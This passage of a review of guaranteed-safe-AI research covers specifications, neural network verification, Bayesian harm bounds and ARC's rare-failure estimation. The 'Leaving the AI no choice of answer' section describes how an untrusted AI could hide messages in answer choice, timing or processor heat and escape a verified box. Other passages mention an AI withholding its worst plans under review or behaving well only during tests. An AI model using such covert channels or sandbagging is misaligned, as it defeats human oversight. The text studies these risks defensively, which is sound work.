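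Formal specifications would still be useful in a laboratory, since the rules for doors, air and waste would prevent some accidents. But the exercise suggests that the part people can specify may be much smaller than the part they are worried about.

### Avoiding dangerous states instead of describing human values

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification need not describe everything people value. It can list the states that a system must avoid in one setting, while a separate specification describes the task. The verifier then has to show that the AI reaches its goal without entering a forbidden state. This makes the problem much smaller for a tank or a power grid, but it doesn't guard against the flooded village unless someone knows to list it.

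She also suggests verifying only that a backup controller could still recover the system. This is often easier to prove, but people have to specify what counts as safe for the backup, which in the tank example is the controller that floods the village.

Ammann also suggests ways for people to find mistakes in a specification. Narrow AI systems could draw surprising conclusions from a draft, or generate cases that it permits but people would reject. The specification would be a written text with a record of every change, so that many people could inspect and correct it. Ammann contrasts this with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, where it is unclear how the text affects what the model does. She is right that a gatekeeper applies its text more predictably than a trained model does, but it applies the mistakes in the text predictably too.

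Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. This is a fair answer to the objection that only guaranteed safe AI has this difficulty, but it doesn't support premise 5, since every approach could fail for the same reason.

### Which errors people can find before use

In a one-shot setting, a specification error is most dangerous if people cannot discover it until the powerful system acts. People can find some errors almost mechanically. A solver can show that limits of 90 on the tank and 4 on the outflow are incompatible when the inflow may stay at 5. Checking a specification against altered results can show that it wrongly accepts an empty list, if somebody knows the right result.

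Simulation can reveal a missing rule if the world model includes what the rule should protect. If the model contains the stream and the village, people can watch a simulated flood and object to it. But they can miss dangerous schedules if they check at random. When ten of 10,000 schedules are dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 65% chance of including at least one. In the turbine example, a reviewer who starts with the most profitable schedules will find one immediately. It therefore makes sense to have an AI optimise as hard as it can inside the simulation and to examine the plans it ranks highest. However, an AI with hostile aims might hold back its worst plans during such a review.

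If both the specification and the model omit the village, no amount of simulation will reveal the flood. The definition of guaranteed safe AI makes this double omission more likely, because it requires the world model to cover only the effects that matter to the specification. If the specification doesn't mention the village, the modellers have no reason to include the stream. A villager who read the specification might notice the omission, which is a good reason to publish it in language villagers can understand.

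Some harms are unknown to everyone when the specification is written. Around 1930, chemists wanted a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable, and chlorofluorocarbons met both requirements. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. A review in 1930 could hardly have added a rule about ozone. Governments had time to phase the gases out, but they might not have enough time if an AI introduced many new substances and machines within a few months.

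Safety specifications are easier to write for tasks that people have carried out for decades. Power grid operators have learned from many failures which currents and voltages to avoid, and an AI that takes over their work can start with those limits. But human operators also follow rules that nobody thought to write down, and an AI that obeys every written limit could still break them.

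## Verifiers: what can be proved about AI systems and their outputs

Even with a sound model of a power grid and a specification that covers every harm that matters, engineers still need a verifier to establish that the specification holds relative to the model. If a neural network plans the grid's schedules, the verifier could examine the network's weights and try to show that every schedule the network might produce is safe. It could instead check only tomorrow's schedule. For a small network that controls a single machine, it could check a mathematical function that shows the machine stays stable. Checking one schedule may take a fraction of a second, but no existing tool can prove anything strong about all the weights of a leading AI model.

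### Bounding what a network can output

The simplest way to prove a property of a network's weights is interval arithmetic. The verifier starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every number the network computes from them. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1 and y between 2 and 3, then x + y lies between 2 and 4. The real output always falls inside the final range, so if every value in that range is acceptable, the network has the property.

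The ranges soon become too wide, because interval arithmetic ignores how numbers depend on each other. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x ranges from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic treats the two copies of x as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. A network uses each input in many units and passes the results through many layers, so the excess width builds up. For a large model, the final range may include every possible output, which makes the proof useless.

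The verifier can get a narrower range by splitting the inputs. If it cuts the range of x in half, it gets −0.5 to 0.5 for each half, and with a hundred pieces it gets −0.01 to 0.01 for each piece. But a network with ten inputs would need a hundred pieces for each input, or 10^20 combinations.

Expressing each number as a formula in the inputs is usually better, since x − x then cancels to 0. This is exact as long as the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. But many units also replace negative numbers with zero, which puts a bend in the formula, and the verifier has to enclose the bend between two straight lines. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, two units each return x if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the output is the first unit's result minus the second's. The output is always 0, but even with the best choice of lines the verifier can show only that it lies between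 −0.5 and 0.5. If the verifier treats positive and negative x as separate cases, neither case has a bend, and it gets exactly 0 in both.

In this method, called branch-and-bound, the verifier bounds the output, splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and tries again on each part. In the worst case, every unit whose input could fall on either side of its bend doubles the number of cases, so fifty such units give about 10^15 cases.

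### The networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a competition every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,618 problems about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. Two researchers had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, write the second-place tool, vibecheck, over two months.

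A typical problem is to determine whether any change to the pixels of one image, within a small limit, could alter the label the network gives it. A proof that no such change exists covers more images than anyone could test, but they all look almost the same. The proof does not show that the label is right, or that the network would recognise another photograph of the same object.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Its inclusion does not mean that any tool proved something about it, since tools often run out of time, and the organisers allowed six hours in total for its 18 problems. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has about 2,900 times as many weights. The properties people want from a language model are also harder to formalise. A formula for "nearby images get the same label" is easy to write,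 but nobody knows how to write one for "no answer helps to plan an attack".

The competition's rules also show that a verifier's report that a property holds is not yet a proof certificate. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input to check. A tool that reports that a property holds does not have to supply anything checkable, so an error comes to light only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. To discourage careless claims, the organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

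### Rounding and different machines

Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

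This has already affected the competition. In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one kind of hardware but not on another, and they published two sets of results, one of which allowed a small tolerance. In 2026, they ran every counterexample in a fixed software environment. If a counterexample's outputs missed the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still earned full points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's claim that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed environment makes borderline results repeatable but does not settle what would happen on other machines.

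A verifier can account for rounding by widening its ranges to cover every possible order of operations. The tool PyRAT already allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. In a very large model, however, this would further widen ranges that are already too loose. People might instead assume that rounding errors are random, which is reasonable in ordinary use but would be unsafe if an attacker could choose the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

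### Proofs that rely on an explanation of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour, will help with verification. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers (the type of network used in language models) to return the largest of K numbers, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

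With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. With ten numbers there are about 10^18, which is too many to try in practice. A shorter proof can use an explanation of what the network does, which is to give the most weight to the largest number and copy it to the output. The verifier then has to bound how much weight the smaller numbers can receive, which takes far fewer calculations.

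Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks from 151 random starting points, with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more closely gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was that the networks deviated from the explanations in small ways that followed no pattern. These deviations may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that cannot describe them has to assume the worst case, in which they all add up. Larger networks have more of them, which makes the method look less promising for leading language models.

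### Checking what an AI produces

The gatekeeper avoids most of these difficulties because it checks the AI's outputs, not its weights. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Similarly, a computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in well under a second, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product.

Checking a proof is easy, but somebody has to find the proof first, and some properties are too broad to prove. A reader's comment under Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives two contrasting examples. A program could carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. It is much harder to prove that the program will never, through a series of innocent-looking requests, trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, because the proof would need a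 model of every server the program might reach.

Engineers can also verify the software around an AI model. Researchers did this for PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, they proved that the framework enforces its rules whichever recognised action the model requests. This approach works for any AI, but only for rules that the framework can apply to the actions requested through it.

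### Leaving the AI no choice of answer

Ammann suggests accepting only provably unique answers, so that an untrusted AI cannot hide a message in its choice among several valid ones. *Gatekeeper variation*, a forum post that credits the idea to Zvi Schreiber, sets out a procedure for this. People may ask only questions that come with a proof that there is at most one valid answer and that a computer can check it quickly. (Computer scientists call this class of problems UP.) The gatekeeper checks this proof before passing on the question, and then checks the AI's answer. The gatekeeper always responds after exactly one hour, so that the AI cannot send a message through the timing of its answer.

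For example, people could ask for the prime factors of a number in ascending order, since every whole number above 1 has exactly one such list. Without the rule about order, an AI could list the factors of a product of twenty different primes in about 2.4 × 10^18 ways, enough to hide 61 bits of information. With the rule, it can convey only one bit, by either answering or staying silent.

Many practical questions, such as how to schedule a power grid, have more than one good answer. People can try to limit how many answers would pass the check. If at most 1,024 essentially different schedules pass, the AI's choice conveys at most 10 bits of information.

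Asking only questions with one correct answer limits what the AI can add, but that answer may still be dangerous. For example, the secret key to a bank's computers is unique and easy to check. People therefore have to decide which questions are safe to ask.

In the comments under *Gatekeeper variation*, one reader objects that the problems people would want a general AI for are the ambiguous ones. Another points out that an AI could also send signals by varying its processor's temperature, which would affect the building's air conditioning. The post presents the scheme as a stopgap. How much an AI can conceal in its outputs remains an open question, and the British government's AI Security Institute lists it in *Information Theory and Cryptography* among the problems it wants researchers to work on.

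*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) grants that an arbitrarily powerful AI could probably escape from a formally verified box through such channels. It still defends the box, betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The time between the two might be years in a slow takeoff but only days in a fast one.

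### Small controllers that come with certificates

A powerful AI could also design a much smaller network to control a machine, and people could verify the smaller network. Suppose the network is meant to keep the water level in a tank near 50. Let x be the current level minus 50. At each step the network chooses a correction u, and the next value of x is x − u. Engineers want to know that the level will approach 50 from any starting level between 30 and 70, but they cannot simulate every starting level or run a simulation forever.

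They can use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In this example, the distance from the target, |x|, is a Lyapunov function if u is always between 0.5x and 1.5x. The distance then at least halves with each step, so a tank that starts 20 units away is within 1 unit after five steps.

The verifier therefore has to check the condition on u for only one step, with x between −20 and 20. Branch-and-bound can do this for a small network. The condition often fails very close to the target, where even a tiny error in the network is larger than x. Engineers then prove only that the level gets close to the target and stays there.

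For more complicated machines, a second network can learn the Lyapunov function. The verifier searches for a state where the function fails to decrease, and the developers train the network on that state and run the verifier again. The 2026 competition included a Lyapunov problem with six inputs and only 275 weights, and a set of controllers with learned certificates and between 1,000 and 4,000 weights.

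When chance affects a machine, the number may go up even if the controller is good. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. If it is never negative and starts at a, the chance that it ever reaches a higher value b is at most a/b.

Suppose a robot starts ten metres from the edge of a cliff. At each step it moves one metre towards the edge with probability 1/3, and otherwise one metre away. Take a quantity that is 1 at the edge and halves with every metre of distance, so it starts at 1/1,024. A step towards the edge doubles it and a step away halves it. Its expected value therefore stays the same after each step (1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1), which makes it a supermartingale. It follows that the chance of the robot reaching the edge is at most 1 in 1,024, however long it runs.

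Now suppose a wall stops the robot from going more than twenty metres from the edge. At the wall, the robot either stays where it is or moves towards the edge, so the expected value of the quantity rises by a third and the verifier rejects the certificate. This is correct, because a robot that keeps wandering between the wall and the edge will eventually fall off.

Both kinds of certificate turn a question about unlimited time into a check of a single step. But if rain makes the robot slip towards the edge half the time, the limit of 1 in 1,024 no longer applies.

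### What undecidability rules out

Gumbau Mezquita's objection draws on Rice's theorem (1953), which is about properties that depend only on which inputs make a program stop and what it then returns. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, suppose an algorithm could always decide whether a program ever returns the command "open the valve". Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then returns "open the valve". The new program returns the command exactly when P stops. The algorithm could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

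The theorem applies to a method that has to work for every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as Turing's factorial routine. It also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, so it doesn't cover a network that performs a fixed number of operations on inputs within a fixed range. Branch-and-bound can in principle settle questions about such a network, though this may take impractically long. An AI agent that can write and run its own programs without a time limit comes closer to what the theorem assumes.

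In a comment under *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replies that nobody needs to be able to verify arbitrary software, because "we are *designing* our systems so that they can be verified". For instance, a programming language can allow only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Every program in that language stops, so nobody has to work out whether a particular one will.

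Writing programs in a restricted language is a good answer to the objection from undecidability, but some useful programs are impossible or awkward to write that way, and developers may prefer unrestricted systems if those are more capable. The answer also doesn't cover networks whose weights come from training, since nobody designed them to be easy to verify.

### Turning what a network has learned into code

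In a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using the most powerful networks to discover algorithms, but never deploying them. AI would then rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary code with a proof. If Bengio invented a new way to steer a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write a program, which they would then verify, rather than send him along to steer.

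In an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration with the physicist Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers, then used an automated tool to extract a Python program that did the same thing. They used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. Addition suits this method because the only thing to remember from one digit to the next is whether to carry a 1.

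In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automatically extract programs from small networks that had each learned one well-defined algorithmic task. The method produced a working program for 32 of the 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not solve by writing a program directly.

The later talk reports much broader success at a different task, writing verified code. AI systems found proofs for 96% of the programs in one test, up from 68% a year earlier. When AI was given only a specification and had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Extraction would require this ability, but these numbers don't measure how much of a trained network's knowledge can be turned into code.

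Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence. He points out that cats cannot write programs, whereas people can write down a modest part of what they know. A more capable AI would probably be better at explaining its own methods, but the comparison with cats is weak evidence that it could explain the important parts.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, illustrates a possible limit of extraction with a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm they have discovered, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother. Even if somebody extracted that method, proving it correct would require a formal definition of the physicist's mother. Tegmark also expects that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, which people could move into a separate database. A proof could then show that a program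 looks up facts correctly, but not that the facts are true.

### Frontier systems

More than a hundred researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed the *Singapore Consensus* at a conference in April 2025. Its planning committee included Tegmark, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the position paper on guaranteed safe AI a year earlier. Even so, the document concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable AI models, though further research may make such assurances possible.

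By October 2026, nobody had published a result that overturns this judgement. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and the largest network in their competition is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model. The most visible progress since 2025 has been in AI-written proofs about ordinary code, which help verify an AI's outputs but not the AI itself.

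AI-written verifiers such as vibecheck suggest that verification tools may now improve faster. But in the worst case, a verifier that runs a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more units whose inputs could fall on either side of the bend in their activation function. Larger gains would have to come from tighter bounds or from networks trained to be easy to verify.

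## Probability bounds where no proof can be found

Engineers often cannot prove that an AI's plan will never do harm, either because the world model includes chance or because no verifier can handle the AI. In these cases, guaranteed safe AI allows two weaker results. A sound upper bound, level 9 on the verifier scale, gives a number that the probability of harm cannot exceed if the world model is right. An asymptotic estimate, level 6, approaches the correct probability with more computation, but may be far off at any particular moment.

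Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a power grid, the world model gives a probability for every pattern of weather, and the operators accept a 1% chance of a blackout. After an hour, the verifier has proved the schedule safe for weather patterns with a total probability of 97% and found blackouts in patterns with a total probability of 0.1%, leaving 2.9% unexamined. The chance of a blackout is therefore between 0.1% and 3%. The operators can't approve the schedule yet, but they know how much the verifier still has to check. If it proves the schedule safe for another 2.5% in the second hour, the upper bound falls to 0.5% and they can approve it.

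The operators would learn much less from an asymptotic estimate. A program that returns 0 for its first trillion steps and the exact answer from then on is asymptotically correct. If such a method outputs 0.5% after an hour, the operators can't conclude that the risk is below 1%. They would also need a bound on the error after an hour, which would turn the estimate into a finite guarantee.

### The worst estimate among plausible theories

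Both results take the world model as given. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what guarantee is possible when nobody knows which model is right. They call each candidate model a theory, which gives a probability for every possible observation and for harm from each possible action.

Each theory starts with a prior, its probability before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose theories A, B and C start out equally likely. The data turn out to be 14 times as probable under A as under C, and five times as probable under B as under C. The updated probabilities, called posteriors, are then 14/20, 5/20 and 1/20. The theories disagree about how likely a proposed action is to do harm:

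| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

The products add up to an average harm probability of about 0.023. If C is true, the real probability is 0.4, about 17 times as high.

Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Following the most pessimistic member would always be safe, but a long enough list of theories will nearly always include one that predicts disaster, so Bengio and colleagues consider only the plausible ones. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The cautious bound is the highest harm probability among the theories they keep.

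In the example, A always counts as plausible. B's posterior is about 26% of the combined 0.95 for A and B, and C's is 5% of the total. If α is 0.1, only A and B count as plausible and the bound is 0.01. If α is 0.05 or lower, C counts too and the bound is 0.4. With α at 0.1, the bound meant to be cautious is lower than the plain average, so a guardrail with a harm limit of 0.02 would approve the action under the cautious rule but block it under the average.

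Under the main theorem, if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound is never lower than the real probability of harm, at any time and for any action. In the example each prior is 1/3. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α has to be below 1/60, so C counts and the bound is 0.4. A bound of 0.01 requires α above 0.05, for which the theorem gives less than 85% confidence.

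The proof, like the certificate for the robot near the cliff, uses a supermartingale, which here is the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior when that theory generates the data. It starts at 3, so the chance that it ever reaches 60 is at most 3/60, or 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior stays above 1/60 however much data comes in, and the rule keeps the theory. The guarantee holds from the first observation onwards, even if conditions change, provided the true theory describes the change.

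The 5% chance that the bound fails adds to the risk. If a guardrail approves an action with a bound of 0.01, the theorem guarantees only that the total risk is at most 0.06. To keep the total near one in a million, δ, the chance that the bound fails, also has to be about one in a million. Any theory with a posterior probability above about one in three million then counts as plausible.

Another of the paper's theorems covers independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product in the table, which is C. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that the estimate is certain to be high enough only after some number of observations. The theorem does not give this number, and it can be large. Suppose C is true, and its predictions about the data differ from A's only in that a warning light comes on in 2% of steps rather than 1%. It would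 typically take about 1,350 steps to turn odds of 14 to 1 in favour of A into 14 to 1 in favour of C.

### A test on a slot machine that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if it pays out too much. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features raise the payout. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible list. It learns from each payout and favours the arms it expects to pay most, which are also the most dangerous. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a set limit. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

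When α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. For values in between, the cautious rule performed much like the plain average, and sometimes did worse on both reward and explosions. Since each prior is 1/1,024, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, and gives no assurance if α is above about 0.001.

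When the limit was 10% per pull, the machine often exploded even if the guardrail used the true list, because the risk accumulates with each pull. At exactly 10% per pull, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is 93%.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the agent chose arms at random. For larger values of α, the bound was high enough much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but this result came from the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low. In a one-shot setting, such an average would be misleading, because the errors that matter are those about the most dangerous actions.

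### Scientist AI and LawZero

No computer could calculate exact posteriors over every theory of the real world, so Bengio wants to train a neural network to approximate them. He calls the design Scientist AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. LawZero had $30 million in funding and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The Gates Foundation added a grant that August (LawZero, 2025). By January 2026 Bengio was much more hopeful than he had been three years earlier. He told Fortune he was now convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

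LawZero published its formal argument in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes the Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data separate facts from claims. For example, the data record as fact that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, but the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim itself is to be true. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed set of data and never for the effects of its answers. A guardrail built on the Predictor would block risky actions by other AI systems.

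The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would let serious harm past the guardrail. If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, R is the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this fraction. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

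Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. These are arguments rather than measurements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

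The 2024 bound concerns whether an action is harmful, while this theorem concerns whether the Predictor will systematically hide harm. It does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger against the posterior, even if the posterior is wrong about the world. In the three-theory example, an honest Predictor would approximate the average and report about 0.023, even if C were true and the real probability were 0.4. The cautious rule was meant to prevent this error, so an honest Predictor still needs a wide safety margin.

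The paper gives requirements for a Scientist AI, not a finished design. For instance, it has no algorithm for separating facts from claims. It also calls for a Predictor that does not start from an existing language model. TRT World reports that Bengio told The Guardian the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the AI it monitors. He hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

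### Estimating failures too rare to observe

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, looks for evidence, short of proof, about unseen failures. Testers who know that two safeguards fail independently can test each one separately, which takes fewer trials than testing them together. ARC's approach extends this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million trials of the separate conditions are enough to estimate the catastrophe's probability at 10^-18, while measuring it directly would take around 10^18 trials.

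A sound bound can use this shortcut only if somebody proves that the conditions are independent. Someone making a heuristic argument assumes that quantities are independent and revises the estimate if somebody points out a reason why they are not.

This presumption could help with the small, patternless deviations that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs about transformers. If a thousand deviations can each shift an output by 0.01 in either direction, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 10. If their directions are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.3. This is a reasonable estimate, but it would be badly wrong if training had made the deviations shift the output in the same direction.

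ARC's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a method that works from a network's structure can always match random sampling. Given a short explanation of that structure, the method should be at least as accurate on average as sampling with the same amount of computation. It must never extrapolate from seen cases to unseen ones. Suppose a network returns 1 on a hundred inputs, while its known structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's method would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep an estimate of 0 for the rest, until somebody explained why their average should be different. An AI that behaves well only during tests could fool sampling much more easily than it could fool ARC's method.

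The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tried to estimate rare outputs directly. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling, and that the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, with random weights. The method calculates each layer's averages, variances and more complex correlations from those of the layer before. For wide networks, it estimated the expected error more accurately than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, although some minor operations still take up most of the running time. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve these algorithms.

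Networks with random weights have learned nothing, so they cannot scheme. For trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had by 2025 made what it called substantial progress on a two-layer case in which only the second layer was trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to improve the estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who is back as executive director, calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

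Cryptography suggests a further limit. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its output for each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure form during training. This may be possible when the developer cooperates, but not when all we have is a finished model from a rival or a thief.

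ARC also needs a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and it acknowledges that a more intelligent AI might fool this program. Even an accurate estimate of how often the program flags an output would then miss the worst cases.

### One decision with a deadline

Suppose A, B and C are all false, and the action's real probability of harm is 0.9. As data accumulate, the posterior may concentrate on A because it predicts the ordinary observations best. The cautious bound then settles at 0.001, and more data of the same kind only concentrate the posterior further on A. People could add a theory that something unknown is going on and that harm is certain, but Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under that theory, which nobody can specify. If the added theory's posterior stayed high enough for it to count as plausible, the guardrail would block every action.

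Bengio and colleagues try to include the true theory by allowing any theory that people can write in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Their prior strongly favours short theories. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior, a theory 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of code) has a prior of around 10^-301. Under the 2024 theorem, α would have to be even smaller, so the guardrail would have to check almost every theory that fits the data even slightly. A list of theories that is sure to contain the true one may therefore be too long to give a useful bound.

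A rapid change is a problem even if the true theory is on the list. Suppose one theory predicts that a type of plan is always safe, and another predicts that it becomes catastrophic once AI can design its own hardware. Both make the same predictions before that point, so the data cannot change the odds between them. The cautious rule works better here because it keeps the pessimistic theory if α is low enough, whereas an average weights that theory only by its small probability. But the rule will then block such plans until somebody finds evidence against the theory, which may require building the hardware.

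ARC's methods rely less on past behaviour because they analyse the network itself, but they still require an estimate of the inputs it will receive. ARC is willing to get this from samples, arguing that nature, unlike the network, has not been optimised to look good to people. That is reasonable while most inputs come from ordinary users, but in a fast takeoff many may come from other AI systems, some of which may be trying to cause a failure.

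If the deadline arrives before the search for the worst plausible theory is finished, the computer can only report the worst one it has found so far. If it has reached only A and B, it reports 0.01, although C would have raised the bound to 0.4. An unfinished search can therefore understate the danger, whereas the power-grid verifier counted everything it had not examined as a possible blackout. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to speed up the search. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, since an AI that proposes actions might learn which dangers the estimator misses.

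## Could the guarantees be ready before a fast takeoff?

Premise 6 is that the world models, specifications and proofs can be ready in time. This depends on how long people need to prepare them. It also depends on how long the guarantees would hold, because advocates intend the method for a limited range of AI capabilities. A fast takeoff leaves less time to prepare and takes AI out of that range sooner.

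### What a large proof cost before AI could help

The usual point of comparison is the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls how other programs use memory and the processor. According to Klein (2009), it has 8,700 lines of C code and a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on general tools and libraries. Over the full 20 person-years, each person verified about two lines of C per working day. Klein's team expected the proof for a second kernel to take only 6 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the lines as verified, because the proof left out the code that starts the machine.

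The top-level specification took only about four person-months to draft, a sixtieth of the time spent on the proof, but the first stage of the proof led to some 300 changes in it. About half of all the changes at that stage had to do with bugs.

Changing the finished kernel also took time. One simple new feature took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, which took about a person-year to repair. In a fast takeoff, people would have to make such repairs often, because AI would keep changing both the software and the world the models describe.

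### How quickly AI has learned to write proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether AI can take over this work. In vericoding, an AI writes both a program and its proof from a formal specification. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues reported results for nine general-purpose language models. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after a failure. The success rates of 27%, 44% and 82% mentioned earlier count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. The best single model did less well:

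| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |

Most tasks required a single function, and the solutions were typically under 100 lines long. Among the successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had a specification that an AI had translated badly from another language.

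The rise from 68% to 96% mentioned earlier comes from an easier test, in which models are given 782 Dafny programs and only have to supply the proofs. The 68% is the score of the best single model in June 2024, while the 96% combines the successes of several models in 2025. The best single model in 2025 proved 89%, so the failure rate for single models fell by about two thirds in little more than a year.

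Software in everyday use is harder to verify. Ehrenborg's *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* described a test on curve25519-dalek, a cryptography library whose specifications people had written and checked. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Ehrenborg called this work preliminary and noted that some functions in the library take a human expert days to verify. Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a May 2026 thesis that Tegmark supervised, still described the results on a benchmark from the same library as weak.

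Other results from 2026 are much stronger. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that a small model had proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The previous best was GPT-4's 27%, on a different set of 340 theorems. For each proof, the new model received the necessary definitions and lemmas (intermediate theorems), which the seL4 team had already worked out.

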